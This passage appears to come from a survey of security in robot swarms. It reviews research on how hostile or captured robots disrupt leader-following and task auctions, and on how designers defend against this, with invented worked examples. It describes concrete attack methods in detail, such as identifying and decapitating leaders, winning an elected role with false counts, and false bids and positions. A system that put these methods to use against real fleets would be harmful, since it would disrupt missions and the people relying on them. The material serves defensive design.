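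Honest robots can provide some of the same benefit by occasionally relying on their own sensors. In Zakir and colleagues' simulations, when sensor readings favoured the better option, moderate use of them made a majority for the worse option unstable and made swarms using cross-inhibition more accurate. Heavier use weakened agreement. A robot that sometimes checks for itself can return to following its neighbours, whereas a permanently stubborn one behaves much like a zealot. Expelling every robot that never changes its opinion would therefore also remove the stubborn robots that the designer included on purpose.

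## Leaders: finding, replacing and imitating them

A leader is a stubborn robot that the designer wants in the swarm. The depot robots follow a leader to the site they have chosen, and an attacker with the same influence could lead them somewhere else.

### Appointed, elected and unrecognised leaders

Garland, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour*, define leadership as an unequal potential to affect where group members go. They write mainly about animals, and they warn against dividing a group into leaders and followers, because most members may be both. In their example of a pigeon flock, two birds lead nobody, one follows nobody, and the rest both lead and follow. Who leads can also depend on the timescale. Experienced caribou are thought to guide a migration, while pregnant or nursing females may steer the herd towards better food along the way.

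A robot can become a leader by appointment, by election or by knowing more than the others. An operator appoints a leader by giving one robot the destination, and may also program the other robots to give its messages extra weight. In an election, the robots choose one of themselves by a rule, which can later transfer the role to another robot. An informed minority leads without an assigned role. A few robots know the goal and head for it, and the rest follow because they stay close to their neighbours and match their direction. Garland and colleagues note that informed leaders may be anonymous, and cite a 2005 paper by Couzin and colleagues for the idea.

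### Why operators command through leaders

In *Human vs. Deep Neural Network Performance at a Leader Identification Task*, Deka, Sycara and colleagues describe control through leaders as the most widely adopted way to direct a swarm. The operator needs a long-distance link to only one or a few robots, and the rest follow. Broadcasting to every robot makes the swarm react faster, but the robots then respond less to one another and some may lose contact with the group. Another option is to herd the swarm from outside, as a sheepdog does, but several herders interact in ways that are hard to predict.

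A swarm that relies on one leader can carry on after losing ordinary members, but if it loses the leader, no remaining robot knows the destination. Deka and colleagues call this decapitation, and they argue that a swarm may be more vulnerable than a conventional team of robots if an enemy can identify its leaders.

Some designers use a virtual leader, an imaginary robot whose position all the real robots agree on and follow. But Zheng, Panerati and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Adversarial Approach to Private Flocking in Mobile Robot Teams* that commonly only a few robots receive the commands directly and pass them on. An attacker who captures those robots can still disrupt the mission.

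### Four attacks on leadership

An attacker can disable the leader, take it over, impersonate it, or become a leader in effect by refusing to follow.

To disable a leader, the attacker has to find it and then destroy it or jam its radio. The followers may stay together and even agree on a direction, but that direction need not lead to the depot site. The usual harm is therefore that the swarm arrives late or not at all. An attacker who takes over the leader can do more harm, because the followers will go wherever the leader takes them. Its messages carry valid signatures, and the followers are supposed to obey it.

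Impersonation works only if the followers recognise their leader by some mark, such as an identity number. Signatures give good protection if the leader has its own key. If all the robots share one key, any captured robot can pose as the leader.

Nobody can impersonate an anonymous leader in this sense, because the followers never check who is leading. But for the same reason, any robot gains influence by refusing to follow, so an attacker can use this method without finding the real leader.

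### Why followers cannot tell a leader from an attacker

Suppose the followers are agreeing on a compass bearing by linear consensus. A leader L and a stubborn attacker A do not average, and their rules are

xL(t + 1) = r

xA(t + 1) = c.

Here r is the bearing the operator has ordered and c is the bearing the attacker prefers. The leader and the attacker follow the same equation with different constants. A follower receives r and c but no information about their sources, so it has no basis for choosing between them.

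If every follower is in contact with all the other robots and weights them equally, the followers settle at (r + c)/2. For example, if the leader transmits a bearing of 40 degrees and the attacker transmits 100, the swarm travels at 70 degrees and reaches neither site. Adding followers does not change this result, but adding leaders reduces the attacker's influence. With two leaders at 40 degrees and one attacker at 100, the followers settle at 60.

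The W-MSR filter, which discards up to F outliers on each side, doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example with F = 1, four honest robots that estimated a site to be 20 to 26 per cent dry ignored a fifth that always reported 100. If the fifth robot were instead a leader that had surveyed the whole site and found it completely dry, the followers would do the same arithmetic and ignore its report too.

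Two hostile robots reporting 100 got past the filter, which was a failure. If both robots are leaders, the designer wants them to get past it.

### How many leaders a swarm needs

*Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2018) gives conditions under which followers using W-MSR still converge to the leaders' value. The followers can't recognise leaders, so they filter leaders' values like anyone else's. The leaders' value may also lie outside the range of the followers' starting values, which the filter would normally rule out.

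The swarm needs at least F + 1 leaders. If it has only F, and they switch to a new value while every other robot holds the old one, each follower receives at most F values that differ from its own. It discards them all and keeps the old value.

If leaders can turn hostile, the conditions that guarantee obedience require 2F + 1 leaders. In the example with F = 1, suppose two leaders are in contact with the four followers. If one leader keeps reporting the ordered value of 100 but the other is hostile and reports 0, the followers discard both values and settle at 23, the average of their own estimates. If a third leader also reports 100, each follower discards the 0 and one value of 100 but keeps the other 100, and the swarm moves towards the ordered value.

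The leaders must also be in the right places in the network. Usevitch and Panagou require the network to be strongly (2F + 1)-robust with respect to the leaders, meaning that every group of followers contains at least one robot that hears from at least 2F + 1 robots outside the group. They proved that all honest followers reach the leaders' value under this condition, as long as no follower has more than F Byzantine neighbours and the leaders eventually stop changing that value.

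This condition is much easier to check than the ordinary robustness of a network. The check marks the leaders, then repeatedly marks every follower that hears from at least 2F + 1 marked robots, until no more qualify. The network passes if every follower ends up marked. An order spreads through the swarm in much the same way, because each newly marked follower hears from at least F + 1 honest robots that have already begun to respond to the order, and the filter cannot discard them all.

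A network that is robust in the ordinary sense may still fail to follow its leaders. Usevitch and Panagou describe a (2F + 1)-robust network with F + 1 leaders in which only F followers hear from the leaders directly. If those F followers turn hostile and hold the old value, the leaders' order reaches no one else.

If no attacker can compromise the leaders, the requirement falls to F + 1. Every group of followers must then contain a robot that hears from F + 1 leaders or one that hears from 2F + 1 robots outside the group.

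Usevitch and Panagou simulated a swarm of thirty robots, seven of them leaders, with F set to 3. Each robot heard from fifteen others. The followers started at random values between −25 and 25. Three of the leaders turned hostile, but the followers still converged on an order outside that range. In another run, the leaders changed their order from 30 to −20 and then to 0, and the followers caught up each time. The followers also caught up when the hostile robots sent values that grew without limit.

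Protection on this scale removes some of the reason for having leaders. The operator of that swarm has to command seven robots instead of one, and each robot has to stay in range of a large part of the swarm.

The follow-up paper *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values in Time-Varying Graphs* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2019) relaxes the requirement for constant contact. Each follower stores the latest value from every robot it has heard from within a time window, and filters those values. The network then has to be robust only when all the links that existed during the window are combined. In a simulation of fifteen robots, with five leaders and two hostile members, the links kept switching between three layouts. With a window of twelve steps, the followers converged on the leaders' value.

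The theorem guarantees that the followers will eventually reach the leaders' value, but its bound on how long they take is too loose to be much use. With ten honest followers, a minimum weight of 0.1 and a window of twelve steps, the formula guarantees only that the error will shrink by one part in 10¹³² every 132 steps. The simulated robots were far quicker, but a designer can't rely on the proof to show that a swarm will turn before it reaches a cliff. For networks that change arbitrarily, *Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* identifies which followers are still certain to reach the leaders' value.

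Usevitch and Panagou call strong robustness "a two-edged sword". The theorem applies to any robots that all send the same constant value from well-connected positions, including hostile ones. If a swarm without leaders is strongly (2F + 1)-robust with respect to a set of attackers, the attackers can bring every honest robot to any value they choose. A designer would therefore want to know which sets of robots have this power, but Usevitch and Panagou leave finding all such sets to future work.

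### Identifying a leader by watching the flock

An attacker who wants to disable or capture a leader must first find it. Encryption can hide the leader's messages, but anyone who can see the robots can study how they move.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well an observer could identify a flock's leader from the flock's movement. They simulated flocks of nine quadcopters that kept apart from close neighbours, matched the velocity of those around them and moved towards the middle of their neighbourhood. Only the leader had the route, and it did not identify itself to the others. The observer was a neural network that received the exact positions of all nine aircraft over five seconds and estimated how likely each was to be the leader. In hand-tuned flocks, it identified the leader 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing.

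Zheng and colleagues then tried to hide the leader. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best settings found so far and tries variations on them, to adjust fifteen parameters of the flock. It favoured settings that made the flock fly well and the leader hard for the observer to identify. They retrained the observer on the latest flights after each generation, so the flock was always tested against an improving opponent. The process took 1,500 simulated three-minute flights.

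They found settings that achieved both good flocking and secrecy, which they had expected to conflict, although the private flocks tended to be slightly slower and less smooth. On one straight course, the leader's speed became indistinguishable from the followers' speeds. Leaders were still harder to hide on straight paths than on curved ones, and they were never completely hidden. Even an observer trained on curved flights did much better than guessing when it watched optimised flocks on straight and zigzag routes.

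This observer had unrealistically good information, since it saw every aircraft in three dimensions and wasn't limited to the view from one place. But moderate errors in the positions reduced its accuracy only slightly. Zheng and colleagues did not test other swarm sizes or physical robots.

A swarm that deceives one observer will not necessarily deceive another. Deka and colleagues trained a swarm to hide its leader from a neural network, then showed the same movements to 80 volunteers recruited online. The volunteers watched simulated swarms for 10 to 13 seconds at a time and picked the robot they thought was leading.

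| Training of the swarm | Network correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| No hiding | 86% | 60% |
| Hiding from a network that had stopped learning | 13% | 33% |
| Hiding from a network that kept learning (three versions) | 16–36% | 29–58% |

The network was better than people at finding leaders that did not try to hide, but people did better in every condition with hiding. Deka and colleagues find this unsurprising because the swarm had trained to deceive the network, not a human. In two of the three versions with continued learning, people found the leader almost as often as when the swarm was not hiding it.

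The two scores measure slightly different things, because people made a single choice, while the network's score is the share of the flight during which its current guess was right. Only eight to twelve people judged each version with continued learning. Still, a designer who tests concealment against one trained observer should expect it to work less well against a different one.

Changing the leader during the mission makes it harder for an observer to find the leader, according to Mavridis, Suriyarachchi and Baras in *Detection of Dynamically Changing Leaders in Complex Swarms from Observed Dynamic Data*. Their detection method uses short observations and Granger causality, a statistical idea in which one robot's movement "causes" another's if its past improves predictions of what the other will do next. Followers complicate this because they move so similarly that each seems to predict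 the rest, so Mavridis and colleagues look for a robot whose past predicts the movements of all the others about equally well.

### Identifying a leader by disturbing the flock

Bachoumas and Artemiadis (2025), in *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies*, argue that an adversary can learn more by provoking a flock of robots and observing how they react than by watching what they do when left alone. They trained a robot, the prober, to move in among a flock and work out which member was leading.

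The prober had no information about the flock's rules or which robots influenced which. It observed the robots' relative positions at intervals and counted how often it came close to each one. Both leaders and followers moved away when the prober was near. The prober learned to concentrate its encounters on the leader through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. A separate statistical step then used the record of encounters to estimate the probability that each robot was the leader.

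Bachoumas and Artemiadis trained the prober on flocks of fifteen and tested it in 1,000 simulated runs with nineteen robots. It found the leader in 75.8 per cent of runs, compared with about 5 per cent for guessing. The prober still succeeded in 70.7 per cent when the flock could move at up to 0.5 metres a second but the prober was still limited to about 0.3 in each direction. It was often less confident when it was wrong, which would help an attacker decide whether to act or keep probing.

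They also tested the prober, without retraining it, on flocks of six to nineteen robots. It kept earning high rewards, but they do not report how often it named the right robot in these tests. The evidence that its accuracy carries over to other flock sizes therefore comes from flocks of nineteen.

The physical tests used seven small wheeled robots and a prober in an arena of about five metres by four. In one run, the prober approached the group, met a follower after 25 seconds, moved into the middle and had identified the leader by 100 seconds. In another, the experimenters hid two followers from the prober partway through, and its confidence in the true leader dropped from 93 to 41 per cent and then recovered. These are individual examples with no overall success rate. The prober also got the robots' positions from a motion-capture system, which an attacker in the field would not have.

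The simulated leader may also have been easier to find than many real ones, because it influenced every follower directly at any distance and the flock did not try to hide it. Bachoumas and Artemiadis suggest using the prober as a training opponent for flocks that do try to hide their leaders. Zheng and colleagues did this with an observer that only watched. Until someone runs the experiment with a prober, it is unclear how well concealment would work against probing.

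### Capturing an elected role

If robots choose their leaders by a rule, an attacker can try to become a leader instead of identifying one. Gandhe and Otte studied this in *Decentralized Robot Swarm Clustering*, using swarms that had to divide themselves into groups of nearby robots, a common first step in forming teams or dividing work.

In one of their methods, a version of the standard k-means algorithm, each group has a root robot. Every other robot joins the group of the nearest root, and messages travel between them along tree-like branches. The root then hands its role to the neighbour that reports the most robots on its branch. As this repeats, the role moves step by step towards the middle of the group.

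No robot checks the reported numbers, so a hostile robot that exaggerates the number for its branch attracts the role. It needn't be next to the root, because honest robots in between include the false figure in their own totals and bring the role closer. Gandhe and Otte call this a masquerade attack, meaning that an insider supplies false data, though the attacker uses its own identity throughout.

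Their other method, based on the DBSCAN algorithm, has no roots. Robots in densely populated areas average a number with their neighbours until everyone in the group shares the same label. If hostile robots in different groups hold the same number and never update it, the groups converge on one label and the robots treat them as a single group.

Gandhe and Otte tested both methods on 25 robots with one to three attackers, in simulation and on Kilobots. The table compares the quality of the groups with the score for a perfect division, which is based on how the experimenters generated the robots' positions.

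| Method | No attack | Attack | Attack with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| With roots, simulated | 85% | 8% | 74% |
| With roots, Kilobots | 94% | 40% | 71% |
| Without roots, simulated | 97% | 66% | 95% |
| Without roots, Kilobots | 98% | 72% | 99% |

The method with roots suffered much more. The number of attackers hardly mattered, because a single hostile robot could become the root of all three groups. In the method without roots, each extra attacker made the result worse. Gandhe and Otte conclude that more centralised swarms are more vulnerable, and their results support this for these two methods. The results are also evidence that passing a role from robot to robot does not by itself protect it.

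To detect exaggerated claims, Gandhe and Otte had each robot list the members of its branch instead of only counting them. If two branches listed the same robot, the other robots treated both as suspects. The lists make messages longer as the swarm grows, and the attack did some damage before the robots isolated the attacker.

In the method without roots, robots ignored any neighbour whose number stayed the same for too long while differing from their own. This worked almost perfectly against attackers that never changed their number, but Gandhe and Otte acknowledge that attackers sending varied values would require a better detector. In a swarm with leaders, the same rule would make robots ignore a legitimate leader that kept repeating its order.

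### Steering a swarm that has no leader

Designers sometimes leave out leaders for security reasons. In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) tested a leaderless swarm designed to form a ring around a target and watch it. Each robot kept a set distance from the target and moved away from its nearest neighbour at an angle, which spread the robots out and made them circle. They exchanged no messages, so an attacker had none to forge, but the robots also had no way to check whether a neighbour belonged to the swarm.

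The attackers used almost the same rules as the honest robots, except that they ignored honest robots. Honest robots moved out of their way as they would for any neighbour, and in this way the attackers herded them together and opened a gap in the ring. This makes the attackers leaders by Garland and colleagues' definition, even though they push the others instead of drawing them.

Wolf and colleagues ran 9,072 simulations with 8 to 64 honest robots and two to eight attackers. The largest gap averaged between about 6 and 23 per cent of the ring, depending on how many robots of each kind there were. It averaged 23.5 per cent with two attackers and eight honest robots, and 7.8 per cent with eight attackers and 64 honest robots. They conclude that the attack works better on small swarms.

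That conclusion depends on what counts as a gap. Eight evenly spaced robots already leave spaces of 12.5 per cent between them, and 64 leave 1.6 per cent. If the measured gaps include this normal spacing, as the definition suggests, the attack nearly doubled the spacing in the small swarm but multiplied it by five in the large one. The larger swarm still left a smaller opening for an intruder, which is probably what matters to anyone guarding the target.

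The attack opened no gap at one setting, in which robots moved twice as far to avoid their neighbours as they did to correct their distance from the target. This defence is simple because it only changes the balance between two existing rules, but Wolf and colleagues did not count collisions or test it on physical robots.

### Fixed, rotating and recallable leaders

Fixed leaders are the easiest kind to protect, because the designer can spend money on securing only a few robots. If those robots are secure, F + 1 of them are enough instead of 2F + 1. But an enemy who identifies a fixed leader can use that knowledge for the rest of the mission.

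Rotating the role makes this knowledge go out of date, but perhaps not fast enough. The observer in Zheng and colleagues' study needed only five seconds of movement, so a swarm that changed leaders every few minutes would soon reveal each new one. Rotation helps more if the enemy is slow to act, for example because it must physically reach the leader. It also lets the swarm continue after losing a leader, if the next one already knows the destination. Every robot that might lead must then carry that information or be able to get it, so an enemy could learn it by capturing any of them.

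Rotating the leader spreads the risk from hostile insiders without reducing it. Suppose that two of twenty robots are hostile and the swarm picks its leader at random (the numbers are invented). A fixed leader has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile and controlling the whole mission. If the swarm instead draws a new leader for each of ten equal periods, the chance that a hostile robot leads at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, but the expected share of time under a hostile leader is still 10 per cent. Rotation is therefore better if the swarm can recover from a period under a hostile leader, and worse if one such period can ruin the mission. The calculation also assumes a fair draw. Under a rule like the one Gandhe and Otte attacked, a hostile robot might win every time.

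A swarm can also let the followers dismiss a leader. They follow it because they don't know the way, so they can't easily judge whether it is going wrong. But they can check simpler things, such as whether it has left an area that the operator marked out beforehand or given different orders to different robots.

A vote to dismiss a leader depends on the quorum, just as the choice of a site does. If the quorum is high, hostile robots can protect a bad leader by not voting. They can remove a good leader when the quorum is low, with the help of only a few honest robots that doubt the leader.

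Castelló Ferrer and colleagues have proposed using a blockchain to follow leaders when some robots are Byzantine. In principle, if a leader had to post its orders to a shared, tamper-resistant record, it could not tell one group to go left and another to go right without both groups finding out. A smart contract could also hold back an order until enough leaders had posted the same one. With three leaders, of which at most one is hostile, two matching orders would be enough. However, a flock that has to turn within seconds might not be able to wait for the record to reach every robot. Followers also could not use the record to detect a hostile leader that gives everyone the same wrong direction when there is no other leader to contradict it.

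Having several leaders at once therefore protects a swarm against the capture of leaders better than frequently changing a single one. It is also the only one of these arrangements supported by a proof, though the proof requires far more contact between robots than most swarms have. Rotation is still worth adding where the main danger is that an enemy will find and destroy the leaders, as long as no robot can become a leader merely by claiming to deserve it.

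## Task allocation: false bids and false demand

When the depot robots reach the site, they have to divide the work so that some carry crates, some clear the path and no two set off for the same crate. They can hold an auction, in which each robot bids on the tasks it could do well and the highest bidder for each task gets it. Or each robot can decide alone, taking up a task with a probability that depends on how much of that work seems to need doing. A hostile robot attacks an auction by lying about how well it can do a task, and attacks robots that decide alone by lying about how much work there is.

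An attacker needs less influence to disrupt a task auction than a vote. Zealots must win over most of the swarm before it chooses the wrong site, but a malicious robot does damage as soon as it wins a task. Auctions are designed to avoid duplicated work, so the other robots then leave that task alone.

### An auction without an auctioneer

The standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How published in 2009. A bundle is the list of tasks that one robot plans to do. Each robot also keeps a table with the highest bid it knows of for each task and the name of the robot that made it. The algorithm then runs as follows:

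1. The robot calculates how much each task would add to the value of its current route, trying the task at every position in the route.
2. It ignores any task for which this gain is no higher than the bid in its table. From the rest, it adds the task with the largest gain to its bundle and enters its own bid and name in the table.
3. It repeats these steps until its bundle is full or it cannot outbid anyone.
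4. It exchanges tables with its neighbours. A higher bid normally replaces a lower one, and time stamps help the robots work out whose information is newer.
5. If another robot has outbid it for a task, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards, because it valued those on the assumption that it would also do the one it has lost. It then starts again from the first step.

The auction ends when the tables stop changing. CBBA guarantees a division of tasks worth at least half as much as the best possible, provided adding a task to a bundle never makes another task more valuable. It usually does much better, and Wang, Hudack and Mou (2021), in *Distributed Algorithm with Resilience for Multi-Agent Task Allocation*, cite a shortfall of 3 per cent from the best possible value.

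The guarantee also depends on honest bids. Robots pass on the bids they receive as well as their own, so a robot's table consists largely of second-hand claims. In the version for one task per robot, which *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) tests over poor radio links, a robot may forward a claim about a third robot it has never encountered.

### Three robots and two tasks

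Suppose robots A, B and C may each take one task and value the tasks as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Robot | Value of task 1 | Value of task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

With honest bidding, A bids 8 on task 1 and B bids 7 on task 2. C bids 4 on one of the tasks, loses, and cannot outbid the winner of the other. The total value is 15, the highest possible.

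| Attack | Who does task 1 | Who does task 2 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | 15 |
| Attacker bids 1,000 on both tasks, then leaves | Nobody | Nobody | 0 |
| Attacker bids 9 on task 1 and does nothing | Nobody | B | 7 |

The bids of 1,000 do more damage but are implausible next to honest bids of 4 to 8. The bid of 9 is only one above A's and still eliminates more than half the value. After losing task 1, A can't move to task 2 because its bid of 5 is lower than B's 7. A and C therefore stand idle while nobody does task 1. Adding honest robots would help only if one of them valued task 1 at more than 9, so the spare robots that protect a swarm against breakdowns are useless here until something reopens the task.

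### Bids that outlast the bidder

A false bid of 1,000 keeps winning the task after the attacker has left because a CBBA robot bids only when its own value exceeds the highest bid in its table. No honest value exceeds 1,000, so no new bid replaces the false one. The attacker is no longer there to withdraw the bid, and the other robots can't withdraw it. In the version that *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* tests, a message releasing a task clears only the claim it matches and cannot erase a stronger claim by another robot. This restriction is sensible because removing it would let robot A erase the false bid but would also let a hostile robot erase A's honest bid of 8.

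Wang and colleagues solve the problem with the Iterated Auction-Consensus Algorithm (IACA), in which each robot discards the old bids every round and bids its own value on every task, as if it could win them all. The robots pass on the highest bids they have received until every robot has them. Each robot then goes through its bundle in order and keeps the tasks before the first one it no longer wins. If it keeps the whole bundle and has room for more, it adds the most valuable new task it has won. In the example, the false bids disappear in the first round after the attacker leaves, A and B bid 8 and 7 again, and the total returns to 15.

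Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker that joined in the third round, made huge bids on every task and left in the eighth. Under CBBA, the total reward fell to zero and stayed there after the attacker left. Under IACA, the reward stopped growing during the attack and resumed growing as soon as it ended. The written rules of IACA suggest a worse outcome during the attack, because a robot that no longer wins any task should lose its whole bundle. This discrepancy has little bearing on recovery and matters mainly for a swarm that has to keep working while the attacker is present.

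Restarting the bids doesn't help against a persistent attacker, which can make the same false bids in every round. Wang and colleagues argue that repeating them would expose the attacker. That is plausible for a robot that keeps bidding 1,000, but IACA has no step for recognising or ignoring such a robot. An attacker that keeps bidding 9 on task 1 would hold the total at 7 indefinitely without its bids looking unusual.

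Despite its restarts, IACA earned between 99.8 and 100.15 per cent of CBBA's reward in simulations with twenty robots that could all communicate with one another. It also needs less computation. With 60 tasks and bundles of twenty, a CBBA robot makes 9,940 value calculations to fill its bundle once, because it tries every task at every position. An IACA robot makes 60 per round and needs at least twenty rounds, or 1,200 calculations. CBBA had a slight advantage in communication when there were many tasks and the bundles were long.

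However, IACA requires the robots to work in synchronised rounds, and the highest bid must reach all of them before a round ends. The tile-counting swarm that Strobel and colleagues simulated was almost always split into clusters. If such a swarm used IACA, each cluster would pick its own winner for the same task.

A designer could instead let each bid expire unless the bidder renews it, so that a departed attacker's bids would disappear without a complete restart. But an honest robot that lost contact for longer than the expiry time, for example behind a hill, would also lose its tasks, and might keep working on them while another robot did the same work. A longer expiry time would reduce this duplication but leave a departed attacker's bids in place for longer.

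### Bids that look normal

An obvious precaution is to reject impossible bids. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a task's value to a robot is

r = c · λ^δ,

where c is the task's initial value, λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and δ is the time until the robot would finish the task. Since δ cannot be negative, no honest bid can exceed c. Robots that knew c could therefore have rejected the huge bids in the simulated attack, although neither algorithm includes this check.

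The check would not stop modest exaggeration. Suppose c is 10 and λ is 0.9 per minute. A robot that needs two minutes bids 8.1, and an attacker that claims to need one minute bids 9. Exaggerating a bid this way amounts to lying about position or speed. The attacker may not have to lie, though. If it drives to within a minute of the task, its bid of 9 is accurate, and inspecting bids cannot reveal that it never does the work.

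False positions do great damage in simulated taxi fleets. These have a central dispatcher, so they are not swarms, but the dispatcher assigns work on the strength of each vehicle's own report, much as robots in an auction do. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2025), in *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment*, used taxi requests from the centre of San Francisco. Hostile vehicles reported that they were at a passenger's pickup point, won the request and left the passenger waiting. The team compared three ways of assigning requests:

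- **Greedy assignment** takes the free vehicles one by one and gives each the nearest remaining request.
- **Assignment without reassignment** matches all the free vehicles and requests together to reduce total travel, and then keeps each match until the pickup.
- **Assignment with reassignment** repeats the matching every minute for all vehicles that have no passenger on board.

Each simulation covered four days, with 100 different sequences of requests. Hostile vehicles made up about 30 to 75 per cent of the fleet. Cancelled requests kept accumulating under all three methods. Reassignment was especially vulnerable to attackers that knew where the honest vehicles were and how the dispatcher worked. These attackers could predict which requests honest vehicles would get, claim them, and pick new targets a minute later, so honest vehicles kept turning round on the way to a passenger. Without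 reassignment, an attacker could block a request until it expired but could not keep redirecting the same honest vehicle.

This is a problem for designers, because reassignment is also the natural remedy when a robot wins a task and then breaks down. Reopening a task because its winner has made no progress helps the honest robots, but reopening every task whenever any robot reports a new position gives the attacker another chance to interfere.

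A much smaller attack can be enough. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) added hostile vehicles to a fleet of 35 honest ones that used reassignment. A single hostile vehicle made the cost of unserved requests keep growing. Limiting how far reported positions could be from the true ones did not remove the harm, and smaller lies were harder to distinguish from honest errors. But the team estimated that demand required 34.57 vehicles, so the 35 honest ones left a margin of only about 1 per cent. A fleet with more spare capacity might have absorbed one attacker.

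In the same simulations, a dispatcher that simulates future requests before assigning current ones can do worse than one that uses only current requests when the fleet contains undetected attackers. Simulating future requests normally improves performance, but here the forecasts include vehicles that will never pick anyone up.

An operator who watches only the number of waiting requests may miss the attack. In a hypothetical example, an attacker blocks six requests an hour, and each expires after ten minutes. On average, this adds only one request to the queue, but 144 requests fail in a day. In the 2025 simulations, the queue stayed bounded while cancellations kept rising, so Francos and colleagues recommend counting missed deadlines separately.

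### Treating a bid as a promise

The value formula lets robots check a bid later. With c at 10 and λ at 0.9 per minute, a bid of 9 is in effect a promise to finish within a minute. If nobody has done the task by then, the others can reopen it. A would then finish a minute later than it would have without the attacker, so its work would be worth 7.3 instead of 8.1. One such loss is small, but if the attacker could win the reopened task repeatedly, seven false wins would reduce the value of A's work to less than half its original level. The swarm therefore also has to record which robots broke their promises and stop giving them tasks.

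Methods already exist for reopening tasks after honest failures. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) describes earlier work that compares a task's progress with what the robots expected and reallocates the task when the difference passes a threshold. According to the paper, waiting for the threshold to be reached wastes time. A hostile robot could exploit the same delay by working just fast enough to keep the difference below the threshold.

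Some of the methods described there also send several robots to the same task in case one is delayed. This also protects against dishonest bidders if the designer knows how many there may be. With at most F hostile robots, the F + 1 highest bidders for a task must include the best honest one, unless it is busy elsewhere. In the example with F = 1, the attacker and A would both go to task 1, A would do the work, and the total would be 15 again. However, the swarm can work on fewer tasks at once. If F = 2, a swarm of twenty sends three robots to every task and can work on only six at a time.

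### Contradictory and changing bids

A hostile robot can also attack the robots' agreement on who does which task. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues that small discrepancies over who owns a task can lead to duplicated effort and gaps in coverage, even though every robot is working normally. The three-robot auction shows how a gap can arise. Suppose A and B can communicate only through the attacker, which tells A that B has bid 9 on task 1. A gives up the task. B never made that bid and carries on with task 2, so nobody does task 1. The attacker's name doesn't appear in A's table or B's.

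Signatures prevent this version of the attack, because the attacker can't sign a bid as B. The attacker can still withhold bids, though. If it is the only link between A and C and does not pass on A's bid of 8, C will also set off for task 1.

Changing a bid repeatedly can do more harm than exaggerating it once. When a CBBA robot loses a task, it also drops every task it added to its bundle later, so an attacker that outbids it on the first of twenty tasks makes it release all twenty. If the attacker keeps withdrawing and bidding again, the robot may have to rebuild its bundle each time, its neighbours have to respond to the tasks it drops, and the auction may never settle.

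A partial-agreement version of CBBA is meant to resist exaggerated and changing scores. Ordinary CBBA assigns each task separately to the highest bidder. Here, the robots also exchange plans and agree on parts of them, so one false bid should disturb less of the overall plan. This is still unlikely to help much against an attacker whose plan is reasonable and whose bid is only slightly too high.

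A single false bid can also do more damage when robots compare whole plans. In *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), robots group tasks and settle conflicts by comparing the total cost of each sender's allocation. This total combines the distances between the tasks in a group with the sender's bid for the task where it would begin. A receiver that knows where the tasks are can check the distances but not the bid, so a false bid could win a whole group of tasks instead of just one.

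### Dividing work when an attacker will disable one worker

The attackers so far have been inside the swarm, but one outside it can wait until the robots have divided the work and then disable the robot whose loss would do the most harm. Hajaj and Vorobeychik (2017) analyse this as a game in *Adversarial Task Allocation*. A defender assigns a fixed number of tasks to workers, which could be computers, robots or people. The attacker then picks one worker, and the defender gets nothing from that worker's tasks. Each worker i completes a task correctly with a known probability pᵢ.

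The defender should give every task to the best worker if there is no attacker, but that plan yields nothing when there is one, so the defender then has to spread the tasks among workers. If the tasks are equally valuable, it should assign one worker to each task rather than use its limited budget on duplicate assignments.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten tasks are divided among three workers who succeed with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The best fixed division gives them three, three and four tasks, for 2.7, 2.4 and 2.4 expected successes. The attacker disables the first worker, which leaves the defender with 4.8. The least reliable worker gets the most tasks because the attacker targets whichever worker would achieve the most, so the defender does best by making the workers' expected successes almost equal. Without an attack, this division yields 7.5 expected successes,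 compared with 9 from giving every task to the best worker.

The defender can do slightly better by choosing at random, if the attacker knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Hajaj and Vorobeychik proved that the defender loses nothing by giving all the tasks to one randomly chosen worker, with worker i's chance of selection proportional to 1/pᵢ. If the defender draws from the k best workers, the expected number of successes out of m tasks is

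m · (k − 1) / Σ (1/pᵢ).

In the example, k = 3 gives 20/4.03, or about 4.97, and k = 2 gives only 4.24. The chances of selection are about 28, 31 and 41 per cent.

So keeping the draw secret adds only 0.17 successes to the 4.8 from the fixed division. This agrees with Hajaj and Vorobeychik's experiments, in which the advantage of randomising was small and shrank as the number of tasks grew. They therefore suggest a fixed division when the defender is unsure what the attacker can observe. A fixed division suits robots working in the open, where an enemy can see which robot is doing what. It also avoids relying on one robot for the whole job, which matters if robots can break down for reasons other than an attack.

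The method needs a central planner, and finding the best division becomes much harder when tasks differ in value. The planner must also know how good each worker is. If the planner relied on the workers' own reports, a hostile worker could get a larger share of the tasks by understating its ability, whereas in an ordinary auction it would have to overstate it.

### False demand

Threshold methods need no auction and hardly any agreement. They come from models of insect colonies, in which an ant takes up a job when the need for it becomes strong enough. In a common version, a robot takes up a task with probability

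P = s² / (s² + T²),

where s is the demand the robot perceives and T is its threshold. When demand equals the threshold, the probability is one half.

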